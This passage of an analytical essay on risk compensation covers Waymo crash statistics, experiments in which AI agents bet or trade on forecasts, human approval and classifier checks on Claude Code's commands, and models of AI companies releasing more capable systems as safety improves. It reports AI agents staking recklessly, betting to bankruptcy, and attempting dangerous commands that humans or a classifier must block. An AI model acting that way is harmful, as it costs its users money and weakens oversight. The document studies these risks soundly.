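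Those crashes add to the total only if the trips would not otherwise have happened in a human-driven car. Human drivers covering the same 175 million miles would have had about 660. Zipper notes that if driverless cars were 20 percent safer but increased total driving by 30 percent, crashes would rise by 4 percent. If Waymo's cars replaced all driving and kept their present crash rate, people would have to travel more than five times as far before injury crashes went up. Waymo's own page puts the break-even point at an 80 percent increase in driving, which is too low. Even if every mile with a passenger needed a second, empty mile, each trip would involve 64 percent fewer injury crashes than the same trip in a human-driven car.

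That calculation holds only on roads like those where Waymo earned its record. Waymo left freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them for a useful statistic. The 82 percent figure therefore doesn't directly apply to freeways, where California found a hazard. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, but speeds are higher, and a car that enters a closed lane may encounter a road crew on foot.

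### Situations outside the cars' experience

The remaining risk comes from situations the cars rarely or never met while building their record. Zipper lists Waymos that drove into floodwater and through an active police scene. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights, and many Waymos stopped in place and blocked major intersections. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a power cut could also take down wireless communications, leaving the cars unable to reach the remote staff they seem to need.

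Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transportation technology centre, says that about 95 percent of driverless cars' accidents and failures happen in situations that are routine for humans. Human drivers tend to make mistakes when they are drunk, tired or distracted, but most of them can read a hand signal. A driverless car's long record of avoiding ordinary crashes is therefore weak evidence that it will respond correctly to a closed lane or a police officer in the road.

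Cars with the same software also tend to make the same mistake, like farmers who all follow one monsoon forecast. For example, three Waymos entered the Burlingame closure. So far the worst of these events have been embarrassing or frightening rather than deadly, but the worst case grows with the number and speed of the cars. Shared software lets Waymo correct every car at once, as it did for hand-directed traffic, but the school bus violations after the first fix show that a correction can fail across the whole fleet.

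### Data that could isolate the assertive software

Researchers can already do some of the work with the files described in Waymo (2025), which anyone can download. The files include miles by city and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers, so subtracting one release from the next gives crashes and miles by city for each period. For the rest, the files would need to include the dates when the assertive behaviours went live in each city and the miles driven with each version of the software.

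Even then, crashes are so rare that a large effect could go undetected. With 96 million miles before the change and 175 million after, a standard statistical test would reliably detect a rise in the injury crash rate only if it were about 50% or more. In San Francisco, the city Ludwick was talking about, Waymo drove about 30 million miles before and 52 million after, so the rate would have to double to be reliably detected. Federal reporting rules also changed in June 2025, which makes minor crashes hard to compare across that date, but companies must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment.

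The types of crashes might be more informative than the total number of crashes. Waymo's figures through June 2026 compare the number of injury crashes its cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| At an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
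| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, and other drivers probably cause most of them. The institute's study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. If Margines is right that timid cars surprise people, the assertive software should have reduced front-to-rear crashes. If the cars are using their safety advantage to accept smaller gaps, other types of crash should have become more common. Both could have happened, in which case the total might barely change while some of the risk shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, who don't benefit from faster rides.

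Waymo could get an answer much sooner by installing the assertive software on a random half of its cars in one city and comparing the two halves over the same weeks. SFist reports that Waymo's engineers had been testing various behaviours, so the company may already have a similar comparison. The test wouldn't have to wait for crashes, because the cars' sensors also record near misses. It should count the times someone had to brake hard or swerve, rather than close passes, because assertive cars pass closer by design, whether or not they are more dangerous.

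None of this would work for closed freeway lanes, because the cars meet too few of them. More than a dozen incursions might be a terrible record or a fairly good one, depending on how many closures the cars handled correctly. Waymo could publish the number handled correctly, along with results from staged closures on a test track, before it asks California to let the cars back on freeways.

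## Experiments on people and AI agents that act on AI forecasts

Waymo's crash records mix the effects of better software and bolder driving. Experimenters can separate such effects more easily because they control the odds, the limits and the information, and can see how much a person or an agent risks. Most use bets or trades, where the stake is an amount of money.

### People who rely on AI

A chatbot's forecast for a share is likely to make it look more profitable and safer than it is. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave language models, the systems behind chatbots, past returns and price charts and asked for short-term forecasts. The models extended recent trends too far, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic, and their ranges of possible returns were too narrow.

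Overestimating a stock's return and underestimating its volatility both increase the holding under Merton's rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stock's expected return is 4 percent a year above the safe rate and its volatility is 20 percent. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 should put half their wealth in it. If the chatbot forecasts 6 percent and 15 percent, the rule gives a holding of 1.33 times wealth, so the investor borrows to buy. Chen and colleagues tested the forecasts but not how investors use them, and real investors may discount them.

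Programmers who use Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, choose how far to trust it when they decide whether to approve its actions individually or all in advance. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have stopped checking each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

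These users have probably learned to predict the agent better, so they check less beforehand. Their extra interruptions make up for some of the lost checking, but only where the harm is slow or reversible, since a command may finish before the user reacts. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Asking people to check an agent's actions beforehand was already a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests and start 25 percent of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses permissions. In a company experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Each harmless request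 seems to make people less careful with the next, much as each year without a missed storm would make the trucking firm less careful.

Anthropic has replaced most of these human checks with a classifier, a program that blocks commands it predicts are dangerous. The classifier stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had caught only 6. Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

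Users let the agent do more under the classifier. On business plans, those who use it submit about 25 percent more code changes, and the agent works longer without interruption. But the share of dangerous commands that get through fell from 86 percent to 11 percent, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many for more to succeed than before. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even if programmers on real projects caught half of the dangerous commands without the classifier, agents would have to attempt 4.5 times as many to cancel out the improvement. In this case, a better forecast very probably reduced harm despite the bolder behaviour.

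### Betting through a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can turn forecasts into sensible stakes. Five language models each went through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times, building their own prediction models from past data and betting simulated money at real bookmakers' odds, which included a margin of about 5 percent. They had to place at least one bet every matchday, but could stake as little as a penny.

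| Model | Forecast error above the bookmakers' | Bets per season | Average return | Went broke in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.016 | 115 | −8% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 202 | −11% | No |
| GLM-5 | 0.054 | 221 | −52% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.068 | 360 | −66% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.080 | 178 | −90% | Yes |

The error measure here is log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most. Every model's forecasts were worse than those implied by the odds, so the right stake was close to zero. Six of the 25 runs ended with nothing.

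The two best forecasters lost the least, mainly because they staked little. A bettor that spreads its whole bankroll over the possible results in proportion to its beliefs, at odds with no margin, has a growth rate per bet equal to minus the error in the second column. With an error of 0.016, it would have about 16 percent of its money left after 115 bets. GPT-5.4 kept 92 percent on average. In one run it concluded that it had no edge and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

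That is the opposite of risk compensation, at least in comparisons between models. But a stronger model may be better both at forecasting and at judging its own forecasts, and this experiment can't separate the two skills. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule, but in 9 runs the agent used no principled rule for sizing its bets, and in 7 it wrote code for the Kelly rule without ever running it. One run of Kimi K2.5 ended when the model accidentally bet 98 percent of its remaining bankroll on a single match.

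The agents were also subject to the optimizer's curse. Luton Town had last played in the top division in 1992, so the agents' models had no Premier League results for the club, and their errors about it looked like profitable bets. One GLM-5 agent noticed this and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting on the other two newly promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 judged its apparent edge on a Burnley match implausible but followed its statistical model anyway. The instructions may have encouraged this, because Grady and colleagues had threatened to ban agents that departed from a rules-based strategy, to stop them from using remembered results.

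Better staking was possible. A human with two years of experience in football modelling made 5 percent with 39 bets, though that person's own model put the chance of losing money at 38 percent. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the experts' checklist for a good strategy, which rewards staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount, its average loss over three runs was 0.7 percent. These results come from one season, and newer versions have since replaced the leading models.

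### Real money and prediction markets

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The models traded from January 12 to March 9, 2026, without borrowing, and each could put at most 15 percent of its account into any one market.

| Model | Settled bets won | Largest fall from a peak | Final return |
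|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 52% | 31% | −20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 18% | −21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 26% | −26% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 16% | −16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 31% | −31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15% | 31% | −31% |

None of the models went broke, partly because of the cap and the ban on borrowing. The share of bets won is an imperfect measure of skill, because a contract that costs 20 cents should win only one time in five. Still, the two models with the best records staked very different amounts. Grok 4.20 lost $928 on its worst settled bet, and GPT-5.2 lost $124 on its worst. The least accurate model, Grok 4.1 Fast, lost $500 on one bet, so large bets were not limited to models with good records.

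Grok 4.20 is the closest case here to a good forecaster that overreached. After 17 days of correct predictions about weather and financial markets, its account was up 15.5 percent on February 6. Five days later the account lost 9 percent in one session, when several related positions settled against it. The 15 percent cap applied to each market separately, so it did little to limit losses on bets that could all fail at once. Most of the models' settled positions were on the weather.

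*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models bet on the football World Cup. They picked much the same winners, but their returns on the money staked ranged from −18.1 to +10.3 percent because they staked different amounts and differed in how much they considered the price. Gemini staked the most, $8,660 over 103 bets. It was the best calibrated on its favourite outcomes but had the worst score when the researchers counted the probabilities it gave to every outcome, so whether the best forecaster staked the most depends on the measure. All four models were underconfident about their top picks. A bettor who put $100 on the bookmakers' favourite in every match would have won $1,041, more than any of the models did.

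In *When Agents Trade* (2025), some agents made money in live share and cryptocurrency markets and often beat a buy-and-hold investor. Such gains can be hard to distinguish from the gains of holding a larger stake in a rising market. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark from November, found no run with a significant return beyond what its market exposure explained, and a simple trend-following rule made more than every agent. It advises people who fund such agents to ask how much of the account was in shares, and to treat a few good months as weak evidence. An operator who doesn't ask may reward an agent for taking risk while believing the reward is for good forecasting.

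A few lucky trades can make an agent look better than it is. In a live pilot for *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), an agent placed 236 orders in 129 markets and returned 80 percent. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24 percent.

### Owners who set the leverage

Some agents don't meaningfully choose their own stakes. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied several hundred agents that people had created to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price and allow leverage. Most of the agents traded simulated money at live prices. Owners set five sliders, including one for risk tolerance, and each step on that slider raised leverage by about 0.4.

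Median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets, even though hourly volatility was 5.7 times higher in the most volatile sixth of cases than in the calmest sixth. For the same expected return, Merton's rule would cut the holding in the most volatile cases to about 1/32 of its size in the calmest. The agents instead took slightly larger positions in more volatile markets.

At a leverage of 5, a 20 percent move in the wrong direction would use up all the money behind a position, so the exchange closes the position before then. It closed 0.7 percent of positions this way in the calmest markets and 4.3 percent in the most volatile. In all, it closed 205 of 6,400 positions this way, and they accounted for 74 percent of gross losses. Agents that followed recent price trends with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum held 128 of the 205, though they made only about 11 percent of the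 trades.

In 45 percent of cases, the agent worked out before opening a position how far the price could move before the exchange would close it. It staked no less in those cases, and the exchange closed 5.8 percent of those positions, compared with 1.2 percent of the rest. Barton and colleagues think that stating the figure is a sign that the agent already intends to be aggressive. Attaching automatic exits to each position, at a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain, worked better than the agent's own calculation. The exits improved results by 0.39 percent per position, mostly by preventing very large losses.

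The researchers also replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, so the study can't show whether better forecasters would take more leverage. If the owner's settings fix the leverage, though, a better model would probably use the same amount. That would protect against bolder behaviour by the agent, but the owner could still compensate by raising the leverage setting after a good month.

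In an earlier trading contest by the same laboratory, users put their own money into 3,505 accounts, and the same language model traded for all of them for 21 days. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token within one hour, and the accounts' portfolios grew more alike during the contest. The accounts shared one design, so this is only weak evidence about firms that build their own systems, but the Bank of England worries about this kind of crowding.

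### Stakes, confidence and losing bets

Models can sometimes match stakes to their own confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet an invented currency on their predictions. Bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74 percent of the time, and 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more were right. No model lost money in any round. The models sensibly bet more on the predictions that were more often right, but their smallest bets look too low. They started with a million coins, and at even odds, a 74 percent chance of being right would justify staking nearly half the bankroll on a single bet.

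Penalties for wrong answers seem to affect models' decisions less than they should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models that could decline to answer, under increasing penalties for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence stayed stable and informative, but they declined too rarely and would have scored much better by following their own confidence. Better calibration alone would not fix an agent like this, because it already has a usable forecast of its own errors and doesn't act on it.

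Language models sometimes bet until they go bankrupt, even in games that lose money on average, where no forecast could justify a bet. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six small or older models play a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30 percent of the time. Each bet lost 10 percent of the stake on average, so the Kelly stake was zero. When every bet was $10, between 0 and 3.1 percent of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When models could bet anything from $5 to $100, between 5 and 72 percent did.

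The researchers then gave one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a little more freedom at a time, starting each game with $100.

| Betting rule | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% |
| Model picks a stake up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| Model picks a stake up to $70 in every round | 85% |
| Model picks any stake up to its whole balance in every round | 80% |

The jump occurred when the model could change its bet after a loss. With a fixed stake it usually stopped at the first loss, and in a related run it placed no bet in 44 of 100 games, which accounts for part of the gap. Raising the cap made no difference. A cap on each stake therefore gives weak protection to an agent that can keep playing, and a limit on total losses would protect it better. Telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the harm from letting them choose their stakes.

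### Varying only the forecast

In most of these experiments, the better forecaster was a different model, which also handled money differently. To isolate risk compensation, a researcher would give the same agent forecasts of different quality, keep everything else the same, and record its stakes and worst losses.

Experiments that vary the forecasts given to people or AI agents and measure how their actions change are hard to find. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) instead holds the forecaster fixed and varies the rules for choosing, sizing and limiting trades. Changing the rules materially improved results in a modest sample of past markets.

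*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) comes closest to testing whether AI agents take more risk when they have better forecasts. In one test, copies of the same model answered medical questions and wagered on their answers, but only some had the relevant context. Those without it learned to wager close to zero. Stakes therefore rose with the quality of the forecast, as they would under the Kelly rule. But the models learned this under a payment rule designed to make them wager in proportion to their advantage. An agent without that training might raise its stakes too much, or not at all. A fuller experiment would also vary what the researcher tells the agent about the forecast's accuracy, to distinguish a sound response to a good forecast from a response to an overrated forecast.

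### Agents that train under a harm limit

Training can also lead an agent to spend better prediction on performance. Researchers sometimes train an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average harm, which they call cost, under a limit d:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

A common method penalises an agent for each unit of harm. The penalty per unit rises while the agent's average harm is above a limit, d, and falls towards zero while it is below. If riskier behaviour earns more reward, an agent well inside the limit faces a falling penalty and takes more risk until its average harm reaches d. At the best solution, either the penalty per unit is zero or the average harm equals d.

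Suppose a warehouse robot's collisions per hour rise with the square of its speed, and its limit is one collision per 1,000 hours. Then it gets better at predicting where people will walk, which halves its collisions at every speed. After retraining, it moves 41 percent faster and still has one collision per 1,000 hours, so the extra speed has offset the entire reduction in collisions (an offset of 1). Each collision now has twice the energy, which the limit doesn't restrict because it only counts collisions.

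The offset shrinks if something else holds the agent back. If the robot's motor allows only 20 percent more speed, collisions fall to 0.72 per 1,000 hours, and the offset is 0.44. Replacing the limit with a fixed price per collision can increase collisions. If the value of the robot's work is proportional to its speed, its best speed doubles when the collision rate at a given speed halves, and it has twice as many collisions per hour as before. The offset is then 3, the same as for the Merton investor who got a better model.

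A limit on average damage also doesn't control tail risk, because an agent that does one unit of damage in every run has the same average as one that does 100 units in one run out of 100 and none in the others. Designers can instead limit the average over the worst runs (expected shortfall), or lower the limit d whenever prediction improves.

The arithmetic above describes the best policy under the limit. Real training uses noisy estimates and can leave an agent above or below the limit, so the arithmetic predicts a tendency, not an exact offset.

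### Errors that are cheap to undo

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, suggest that developers will let agents guess more if mistakes become easy to reverse. They study chains of agents that act for a user, such as one that pays a deposit on a flat and then asks a letting agency's agent to handle the application. The software estimates how likely an action is to match what the user wanted, and goes ahead without asking if the estimate is above a threshold. If a failed booking is cancelled automatically and the agent tries again, the developer has a reason to lower the threshold and ask the user fewer questions.

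An invented example shows how large the effect could be. An agent that acts without asking saves the user one minute if it is right. If it is wrong, the user loses nine minutes, or one minute once the developer adds automatic undo. The agent's confidence is well calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and it acts whenever acting saves time on average.

| Per 100 tasks | Before automatic undoing | After |
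|---|---|---|
| Confidence the agent needs to act | 90% | 50% |
| Actions without asking | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong actions | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Minutes lost to wrong actions | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Net minutes saved | 5 | 25 |

The user saves time overall, although errors are 25 times as common and waste almost three times as much time in total. The danger is errors that turn out to be irreversible, such as a forfeited deposit or an email somebody has already read. If one wrong action in 50 is irreversible and loses the user 100 minutes, those errors cancel almost all of the 25-minute gain.

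Bhatia and Neuman propose that the confidence an agent needs before acting should depend mainly on whether the action can be reversed, and that every automatic reversal should count permanently against the agent's reputation, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. They present the effect as a hypothesis and say they have not measured it in working systems. The Claude Code figures make the incentive plausible, since people who approve 97 percent of requests are unlikely to mind if the agent stops asking.

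### Safety instructions in groups of agents

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, makes the much stronger claim that safety measures can make groups of agents more harmful, and compares this to risk homeostasis. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations of interacting agents in 16 languages and scored each group on an index of "collective pathology". The safety measure was an instruction to the agents, not safety training, and the first study raised the share of agents in a group of ten that received it.

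In English, the index fell by 1.84 standard deviations as more agents received the instruction. In Japanese, it rose by 0.77 (p = 0.038). The instruction had the intended effect in eight of the 16 languages, and had no effect or made things worse in the other eight. In a smaller check with models from three families, the benefit in English held for all of them, while the Japanese reversal depended on the model. In another study, the agents told to think as individuals became the main source of the trouble.

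This is probably not risk compensation. Fukui varied the agents' instructions rather than the danger they faced or perceived, so they had no added safety to respond to. Risk homeostasis would also predict an offset of 1 in every language, but one language showed a large improvement and another a reversal. A simpler explanation, close to Fukui's own account of language, is that models learn different social conventions from text in different languages and so carry out the same instruction differently.

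The traffic evidence behind the comparison is also weaker than Fukui suggests. Fukui credits Peltzman with linking seat belt laws to more aggressive driving, but Peltzman did not study such laws or observe drivers. Researchers could test for risk compensation in agents directly by telling some groups that a reliable monitor will catch their mistakes, telling other groups nothing, and comparing how much risk each group takes.

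## AI companies deciding how capable a system to release

When a company releases an AI system, it chooses how capable the system is and how many people use it, much as the betting agents chose their stakes. The company knows far less about the odds than a football bettor does. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) uses a simple model of this choice to show when safety work would lead a company to release a system so much more capable that everyone ends up in more danger.

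### A company that weighs capability against survival

In the model, a released system either causes a catastrophe that kills everyone or turns out to be safe. C stands for how capable the system is and how widely the company deploys it. S stands for the safety work that people outside the company have already done. The chance that everyone survives is

P = e^(−C/S)

For a given amount of safety work, a more capable system is more dangerous. C = 0 represents the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so a company that chooses it may still have something to sell.

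The company's payoff is C + k if everyone survives and zero if there is a catastrophe. Here k is the value people at the company place on surviving if they release only the riskless system. When k is positive, which is presumably the usual case, they would rather live without advanced AI than die from it. When k is zero, they consider life without advanced AI no better than extinction.

The company picks the C that makes e^(−C/S) × (C + k) as large as possible. Each small addition to capability raises the payoff by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit and cuts the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S per unit. The company should keep adding until the two are equal, which gives

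C = S − k

If S is less than k, the company sticks to the riskless system.

When k = 1, each round of safety work makes catastrophe more likely. With S = 1 the company chooses C = 0 and survival is certain. With S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival falls to 0.61. The chance is 0.47 with S = 4 and 0.41 with S = 10.

Doubling S from 2 to 4 halves the danger of each extra unit of capability, so the company wants to double C + k from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C has to triple, from 1 to 3. C/S then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and survival falls. If the company had kept C at 1, survival would have risen to 0.78, so the offset is about 1.8. When k = 0, the company always sets C equal to S, so survival stays at 0.37 regardless of safety work and the offset is exactly 1. Safety work raises survival only when k is negative, meaning that the people at the company consider life without advanced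 AI worse than extinction.

Doubling S raises the company's expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89, so the company hasn't made a mistake. Blackwell's theorem guarantees this kind of gain, since a better signal always benefits a decision-maker by its own measure. But people who care mainly about surviving, or who would get little of the system's benefit, are worse off.

If the company settles on C before outsiders do their safety work, the work can only help. Trammell expects real cases to fall between this order and the reverse, because companies respond to safer technology only after a lag, during which the work reduces the danger.

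The direction of the result is more robust than its size. Trammell also tried the survival formula 1 − C²/S, under which survival is two thirds for any S when k is zero. With k = 1, that formula gives survival of 0.89 at S = 1, 0.80 at S = 5 and 0.75 at S = 16. More safety work still lowers survival, but by much less than under the earlier formula.

### The valley in the middle

More capable systems cost more to build and run, so even if there were no danger, a company wouldn't want to go beyond some level of capability. The simplest way to add this to the model is to put a ceiling on C. With a ceiling of 3 and k still at 1, survival falls and then recovers.

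| Safety work (S) | Survival with no ceiling | Capability chosen with a ceiling of 3 | Survival with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

Once the company reaches the ceiling, it gains nothing by taking more risk, so the full benefit of further safety work goes to raising the chance of survival. Trammell thinks the change would be more gradual in practice, since a company close to its ceiling would still take slightly more risk as safety improves.

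Aviation probably went through such a U shape. If aeroplanes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do now. After flying became common, further work on safety made each flight much safer, because passengers gain almost nothing from reckless flying. Racing drivers are far from their ceiling, which fits their large offsets.

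*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four problems that could make work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, increase large-scale risks. Trammell equates one of them, the "dangerous valley problem", with risk compensation. In the table, the valley is the drop in the middle, where there is enough safety to make a release attractive but too little to make it safe. Starting from S = 2, a safety programme has to triple S to 6 just to get survival back to 0.61, and would have to raise S to about 300 to reach 0.99.

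The kind of safety work matters as much as the amount. In the model, S helps at every level of capability, so doubling it lets the company double capability at the same risk. Trammell compares this to a better way of growing carrots, which makes carrots cheaper and may lead people to eat fewer potatoes. Risk compensation would be smallest for safety work that made the system the company already planned to release much safer but left more capable systems as dangerous as before.

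Suppose S is 2 and a new technique raises survival to 0.95 for systems up to C = 1 but does nothing for more capable ones. The company's payoff at C = 1 rises to 1.9, while a more capable system would give it at most 1.21, so it stays at C = 1. Survival rises from 0.61 to 0.95, and no increase in capability offsets the gain.

### Evaluations as forecasts

Before a release, companies and outside testers evaluate what a system can do and how it behaves. An evaluation is a forecast of what will happen if the company releases the system, and doesn't make the system itself any safer. Trammell therefore separates evaluations from safety work, and suggests them as a way to reduce risk when a company is underestimating the danger. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, similarly treats risk evaluation, safety progress and restraint on capabilities as three separate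 factors.

Trammell did not work out how forecasts affect the model, so the cases below extend it. Suppose the true S is 2 and k is 1, but the company has to estimate S. It chooses C based on its estimate, but whether anyone survives depends on the true S.

| Company's estimate of S | Capability it chooses | True chance of survival | After a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
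| 3 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

A company that believes S is 4 has an expected payoff of 0.89, less than the 1 it would have got from the riskless system. Correcting its forecast nearly triples the chance of survival. A company that believes S is 1 keeps everyone safe only because its forecast is wrong, so correcting the forecast puts people at risk. Better information raises both companies' expected payoffs, but it helps everyone else if the company had been too bold and harms them if it had been too cautious.

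If companies err equally in both directions, the forecast slightly lowers survival in the model. Average survival is 0.68 for a company that is equally likely to estimate S at 1 or 3, and 0.61 for a company that knows the true value. I wouldn't put much weight on this gap, because it depends on the curvature of the survival formula. But it does mean that the case for evaluations depends on companies being too optimistic more often than too pessimistic.

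There is some reason to think AI companies are too optimistic about the safety of their own systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) looks at industrial disasters and finds that organisations often underestimate risk systematically. It argues that accepting a manufacturer's own low estimate of failure gives people a false sense of control. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8 had a good record on a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently on the new plane in ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal accidents followed. An AI company's evaluation of its own system may be misleading in a similar way, because test conditions can differ from the conditions of use. The evaluation would then be the source of the optimism, as JPMorgan's risk model was.

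Safety techniques can mislead companies in the same way. Trammell suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. If a technique raises S from 2 to 2.5 but the company thinks it has raised S to 4, survival drops from 0.61 to 0.30. About a fifth of that drop would have happened even if the company had judged the technique correctly.

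Evaluations look better when they can tell dangerous systems from safer ones. Suppose each new system is equally likely to have an S of 1 or 3. Without an evaluation, the company must choose the same C for every system. Its best choice is about 0.69, which gives an average survival of 0.65. With a perfect evaluation, it chooses C = 0 for the dangerous systems (S = 1) and C = 2 for the safer ones (S = 3). Average survival rises to 0.76, and average capability rises from about 0.69 to 1.

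Every catastrophe now comes from a system that passed the evaluation, though, much as the trucking firm's losses all came on days with a clear forecast. A system with S = 3 has a 51 percent chance of being safe, down from 79 percent without the evaluation, because the company has scaled it up. If the evaluation sometimes passes a system whose S is really 1, the company releases that system at C = 2, with a 14 percent chance of being safe.

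A capability limit that doesn't depend on the forecast, like the leverage ratio for banks, would prevent the scaling up. Trammell mentions policies that raise S and cap C together. If a regulator capped C at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would increase survival from 0.61 to 0.78. But the company could never release the more capable systems, even when S was high enough to make them safe.

### The climb to Armageddon

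Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, reach a bleaker conclusion without assuming that any company gets bolder. They imagine a rock climber, four feet off the ground, who asks you for chalk. You are certain she will fall eventually. The chalk would let her climb higher first, so she would be hurt worse, and you therefore shouldn't give it to her.

They then apply this to AI. Their argument has four premises:

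- We are sure that an AI safety failure will occur. Their suggested definition of a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- Safety measures lead us to expect more powerful AI at the time of the first failure.
- If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

Together these premises imply that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, which they consider useful because it makes people say which premise they reject. They don't apply the argument to cases like sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time.

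People who reject the first premise can argue that safety will improve faster than danger grows. If the chance of a failure is 10 percent this year and halves every year after that, the chance that no failure ever happens is about 81 percent. If the yearly chance instead levels off at 1 percent, a failure will come eventually.

Cappelen and colleagues think the levelling off is much more likely. Safety depends on fallible people, rules and devices, which limits how reliable it can get. Near-perfect safety also requires a precision that random destruction doesn't, so each further step towards perfection takes more effort. They think using AI to improve safety wouldn't solve this, because even if its powers to protect and to harm grew at the same rate, chance would sometimes put harm ahead, and later lapses would be worse. These arguments give reason to doubt that safety can be perfect, but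 they fall well short of showing that failure is certain. Gan, an economist whose racing model appears below, instead assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts, perhaps because such a system could help align its successors.

Others accept that safety work makes the first failure worse but argue that what matters is total damage. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example, a failure in year t costs $t billion, because AI is more powerful each year. With a 10 percent chance of failure each year, the first failure comes in year 10 on average and costs $10 billion. Safety work that cuts the chance to 5 percent delays the first failure to year 20 on average and raises its cost to $20 billion. But if AI keeps advancing after each failure, expected total damage over 30 years falls from about $47 billion to $23 billion, because there are half as many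 failures.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that if the reasoning is right for one climb, it is right for every climb. In the example, their reply can work only if each failure sends AI development back to the start. Even then, damage averages $1 billion a year with or without the safety work. If damage instead grows with the square of the year, the safety work roughly doubles the yearly average, from $19 billion to $39 billion. So their reply also requires damage to grow faster than the time since the last restart. The assumption that development restarts after each failure seems doubtful to me. Companies don't usually forget how to build a system when it fails, although governments might forbid them to build it again.

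A small, early disaster might do good by frightening people into stopping. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a larger failure would teach more than a small one, because institutions may not apply the lessons quickly enough. They also reject the argument that AI's benefits could outweigh an eventual catastrophe, because anyone making it would need great confidence about both. They are less sure how to answer someone who thinks catastrophe is inevitable and wants to prevent the smaller disasters on the way. They respond that safety might bring the catastrophe sooner, because AI that seems safe would attract more funding. That reaction by investors would be risk compensation in the strict sense.

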